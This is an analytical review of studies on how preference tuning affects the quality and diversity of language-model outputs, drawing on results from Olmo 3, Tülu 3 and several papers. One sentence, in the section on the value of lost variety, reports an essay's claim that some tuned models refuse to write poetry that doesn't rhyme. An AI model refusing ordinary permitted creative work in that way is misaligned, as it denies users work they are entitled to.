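The difference between a finished chat model and its base model includes the effect of SFT, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues measured both quality and variety at every stage of Olmo 3, so their figures show the effect of DPO alone. The table gives results for seven of their 15 tasks, from the Instruct line just before and just after DPO. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, decided the comparisons and assigned the scores.

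| Task | Measure of quality | Quality | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Wins against reference summaries | 20% → 95% | 0.223 → 0.075 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Wins against reference summaries | 72% → 70% | 0.268 → 0.202 |
| General instructions | Wins against the base model | 49% → 74% | 0.170 → 0.120 |
| Stories | Wins against the base model | 93% → 97% | 0.276 → 0.225 |
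| Varied user requests | Marks from −8 to 10 | 4.5 → 5.2 | 0.129 → 0.122 |
| Algebra problems | Correct answers | 56% → 51% | 0.132 → 0.071 |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | Correct answers | 73% → 77% | 0.105 → 0.141 |

Quality rose on five of these tasks and fell on two. On stories, the SFT model already beat the base model 93% of the time, which left DPO little room to improve on this measure. Karouzos and colleagues warn that AI judges have known weaknesses on creative and value-laden tasks, and treat the win rates as context for their diversity results. Still, nobody in this debate seems to dispute that preference tuning usually makes single answers better.

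### Less variety between answers

DPO reduced the distance between answers on six of the seven tasks, by two thirds for news summaries but by only 5% for varied user requests. Kirk and colleagues had found a similar contrast in 2023. RLHF reduced variety in their summarisation experiments, both among answers to the same input and across different inputs, but as Skobelev and colleagues point out, it made no meaningful difference to variety in the instruction-following experiments. The contrast in Olmo 3 likely arose because SFT had already removed most of the variety from answers to user requests and left more in the summaries, though Kirk and colleagues' instruction-following result may have a different cause.

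Both studies compared the answers themselves. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, looked for conceptual diversity, meaning differences in how individuals understand the same concept. They treated a model as a population of 150 simulated people and asked each one twice for the colour it most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". If the "people" really differ, two answers from one of them should lie closer together than answers from two of them. The score for a word is

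d = average of |difference within a person − difference between people| / √2

where the differences are distances between colours. Over 199 words, real people scored 15.82, and no model came close. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts without preference tuning. That effect is statistically clear but amounts to 3% of the human score, so preference tuning probably explains only a small part of the gap between models and people. The score is also a rough one. Each "within" figure rests on a single pair of answers, so plain randomness raises d even when all the simulated people are alike.

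In a second test, people and models judged which of two things is more similar to a third, for instance whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From the answers, Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered the probability for models by about 0.08 on average, and the models mostly did not show more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

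The two Gemma models sometimes showed the opposite result, with more diversity in the preference-tuned version. All ten models had 7 billion parameters and are now old. In some pairs, different developers tuned the two versions separately from the same base model, so differences in SFT data may explain part of the effect.

The premise therefore tends to hold, but it fails for GSM8K in Olmo 3, where DPO made the solutions both more accurate and more varied. The distance among correct solutions also rose, from 0.098 to 0.137, so the added variety didn't come only from mistakes.

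### What the lost variety was worth

*Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, argues that the loss of diversity cripples creative writing because tuned models' outputs start to sound the same. It adds that some models refuse to write poetry that doesn't rhyme.

Yet a base model's variety includes a great deal of rubbish. Quality-filtered diversity leaves the rubbish out by measuring variety only among responses that are correct or good enough. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, used it to compare base, SFT and preference-tuned models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts, each of which describes a kind of input and asks for any function that processes it. They drew 32 programs per prompt and ran them on test inputs. A program was valid if it always returned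 something without an error, and two programs were the same if they returned the same outputs on every test. The score is

effective semantic diversity = number of different valid programs / number of programs sampled

Two programs that add up a list of numbers in different ways count as one program, but a program that finds the largest number counts as another. Using tests instead of a classifier avoids most doubts about functional equivalence, but "valid" is a weak standard because a program can run without errors and still be pointless.

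Preference-tuned models had more effective diversity than SFT models, by 0.77 standard deviations. The advantage was 2.49 standard deviations for models trained with reinforcement learning, but for DPO alone it was 0.39, which could be due to chance. Larger models also had more effective diversity than smaller ones, although on NoveltyBench larger models often give fewer distinct answers.

When Shypula and colleagues compared only the valid programs with one another, the result reversed. Two valid programs from a preference-tuned model were more likely to be the same than two from an SFT model, by 1.31 standard deviations, or 3.12 for models tuned with reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues cite the study as showing higher diversity among high-quality outputs, but for code it shows that preference-tuned models produce more different good outputs per attempt, even though their good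 outputs are more alike.

Both findings can hold because the score depends on two things. If q is the share of answers that are good and D is the chance that two good answers differ, then

P(two answers are both good and different) = q² · D

Suppose tuning doubles q from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts D from 0.9 to 0.5. The probability rises from 0.14 to 0.32, even though the good answers have become much more alike. When q doubles, the user is worse off by this measure only if D falls to less than a quarter of its old value.

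Shypula and colleagues also tested 100 story prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini judging the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. They scored each pair by multiplying the two stories' quality scores by one minus their similarity. Their summary table reports a large advantage for preference-tuned models over SFT models, 1.54 standard deviations, but the raw scores in their appendix don't support it. In the 21 comparisons those scores allow, the preference-tuned model scores higher in 10 and lower in 11, and its average is 0.3 points lower on a 100-point scale.

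The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 shows how close the balance can be:

| Prompt | Stage | Quality | Dissimilarity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | SFT | 68 | 57 | 22.8 |
| Plain request | After DPO and reinforcement learning | 92 | 21 | 16.0 |
| Request with two examples | SFT | 58 | 57 | 18.2 |
| Request with two examples | After DPO and reinforcement learning | 90 | 26 | 18.6 |

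With a plain request, the stories grew alike faster than they improved. With two examples in the prompt, the two changes cancelled out.

How tuned models compare with their base models depends on who did the tuning. The preference-tuned Tülu models had higher combined scores than their base models in 19 of 21 comparisons, while Meta's chat models had lower scores in 10 of 12. Meta's models received strangely low marks for quality, sometimes under 25, so the prompts may not have suited them.

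### Separating errors from good answers

Karouzos and colleagues asked a related question about Olmo 3: how much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes? On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured the mean embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt, then again among the correct ones only. If the distance falls steeply among all answers but hardly at all among the correct ones, tuning has mainly removed errors. The share of the loss that persists is

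share = fall in distance among correct answers / fall in distance among all answers

The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column applies this formula to the averages that Karouzos and colleagues report for each task. IFEval checks whether a response follows explicit format constraints. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short programming problems.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share that persists |
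|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues state lower shares in their text: 83.4% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for the mathematics tasks, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. IFEval has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest in both sets of figures, but the two sets lead to different conclusions about whether most of the loss on MBPP was real.

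The difference between tasks makes sense because a response can satisfy a formatting rule while saying almost anything. Even the base model's correct responses to IFEval were therefore nearly as varied as its responses overall. A programming problem rules out far more responses and can be answered wrongly in many ways, so most of the diversity that tuning removed from HumanEval came from failed programs.

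The two models' figures aren't quite comparable. Measuring distance among correct answers requires at least two correct answers to the same problem, and only 19% of the base model's answers to MBPP were correct. Its figure therefore comes mostly from problems that were easy for it, while the tuned model's figure also covers harder ones.

This study and the one by Shypula and colleagues agree more than their headlines suggest. Both found that tuned models produced more good answers and that those answers were more alike. Which finding matters depends on how the answers are used. A person who reads three or four wants most of them to be good, so a higher q helps. A program that can draw hundreds of answers and automatically discard the failures loses little from a low q, but it needs the remaining answers to differ.

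On MBPP, tuning the Instruct line raised the success rate of a single attempt from 23.9% to 37.8%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded fell slightly, from 54.0% to 53.2%. The tuned model had become more reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally, but it did not solve more problems within 16 attempts. The Think line's 16-attempt success rate rose to 58.0%.

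Variety can also help when a program takes the most common of 16 answers, since scattered errors rarely outvote a correct answer. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Most of the base model's variety was useful here only for correcting its own unreliability, and the tuned model was more accurate with one answer than the base model was with 16.

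None of these tests covers stories, where no program can count the correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues did not separate good stories from bad ones, so they can't tell how much of the lost variety a reader would have wanted.

### Training that aims at both

Papers on several methods, including DARLING and MARA, report more variety than ordinary training gives, with no loss of quality. Verbalized sampling works through the prompt, so it doesn't refute a premise about training, but it means users don't have to accept the loss of variety.

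Comparing methods by a single pair of quality and variety scores can mislead, because any model can trade some quality for variety at a higher temperature. A new method's scores may be ones the old method could reach at a different temperature. Li and colleagues checked for this by sampling at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. At both model sizes, DARLING's curve of quality against variety lay above that of ordinary reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, where a program checks the answers and the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste, DARLING raised both the success rate of single attempts and the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

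Creative writing results from Olmo 3, however, suggest that quality and diversity are in tension. The final Think and Instruct models each beat the base model in 97.3% of story comparisons, but each model's stories were 63% less semantically diverse than the base model's. The RL-Zero versions kept the base model's diversity but wrote no better stories, so no version wrote much better stories while keeping that diversity.

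Olmo 3's developers weren't trying to achieve that combination, though. They used an ordinary recipe, so the result doesn't show what a different one could do. After SFT alone, the Think and Instruct models already won 97% and 93% of comparisons and had lost most of the variety they would lose. If this is a trade-off, it comes mostly from imitating example responses rather than from preference tuning.

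The newer methods' successes are also limited. On open-ended requests, DARLING and MARA started from finished chat models. The annotation method of Springer and colleagues addresses the earlier loss of diversity, during SFT, but has worked only in very small models. No published experiment seems to have combined such methods starting from the base model and then compared both the quality and the range of the stories with the base model's.

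### Three different trade-offs

The claim that helpfulness and diversity conflict may mean that the two must conflict, that they do in today's models, or that they do when measured on a particular scale.

Helpfulness and diversity conflict in principle whenever answers differ in quality, because a model that always gives the best answer has the highest average. The size of the conflict depends on how much the answers differ. If the best of ten names for a filly deserves an 8.0 and the other nine deserve 7.9, a model that uses all ten equally averages 7.91, only 0.09 points below the maximum. Variety among equally good answers doesn't lower the average at all, but if only one answer is right, variety lowers it a great deal and nobody wants it. Skobelev and colleagues add that tuning doesn't have to narrow a model, since with enough human examples SFT moved models towards human levels of variety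 whether they started above or below them. However, their experiments involved imitation, and ordinary preference tuning has a different target, which can be narrow even with unlimited data.

The conflict between helpfulness and diversity is well documented, at least for ordinary training and open-ended requests. It comes from the training methods developers currently use, and better methods could change it.

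The way answers are scored can create a conflict between helpfulness and diversity, or hide one. Between SFT and its final version, the Tülu 3 model given two examples gained 32 points in quality and lost 31 in dissimilarity. Those changes suggest a steep trade-off, but it isn't visible in the combined score, which rose by 0.4. A benchmark that scores one answer per prompt gives developers no reason to preserve variety, and a reward model that gives unfamiliar answers lower scores makes variety look worse than it is. A quality score can also reward originality, which makes a rise in both quality and diversity less surprising. Li and colleagues report, for example, that DARLING's biggest gains on a creative-writing test were for being interesting and original and for avoiding cliché.

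The camps therefore reject different premises. Lake and colleagues deny that most of the lost variety was worth having. Shypula and colleagues accept that ordinary measures show a loss, but deny that users get fewer distinct good answers. Karouzos and colleagues think both are partly right, to degrees that vary with the task.

The DARLING and MARA papers accept that tuning has removed something valuable but argue that it need not. Skobelev and colleagues in effect take the same position. Murthy and colleagues are more worried. They describe a potential trade-off between aligning models with human values and preserving their conceptual diversity, but they too leave open the possibility of avoiding the loss, and suggest looking for forms of training that capture people's values more fully.
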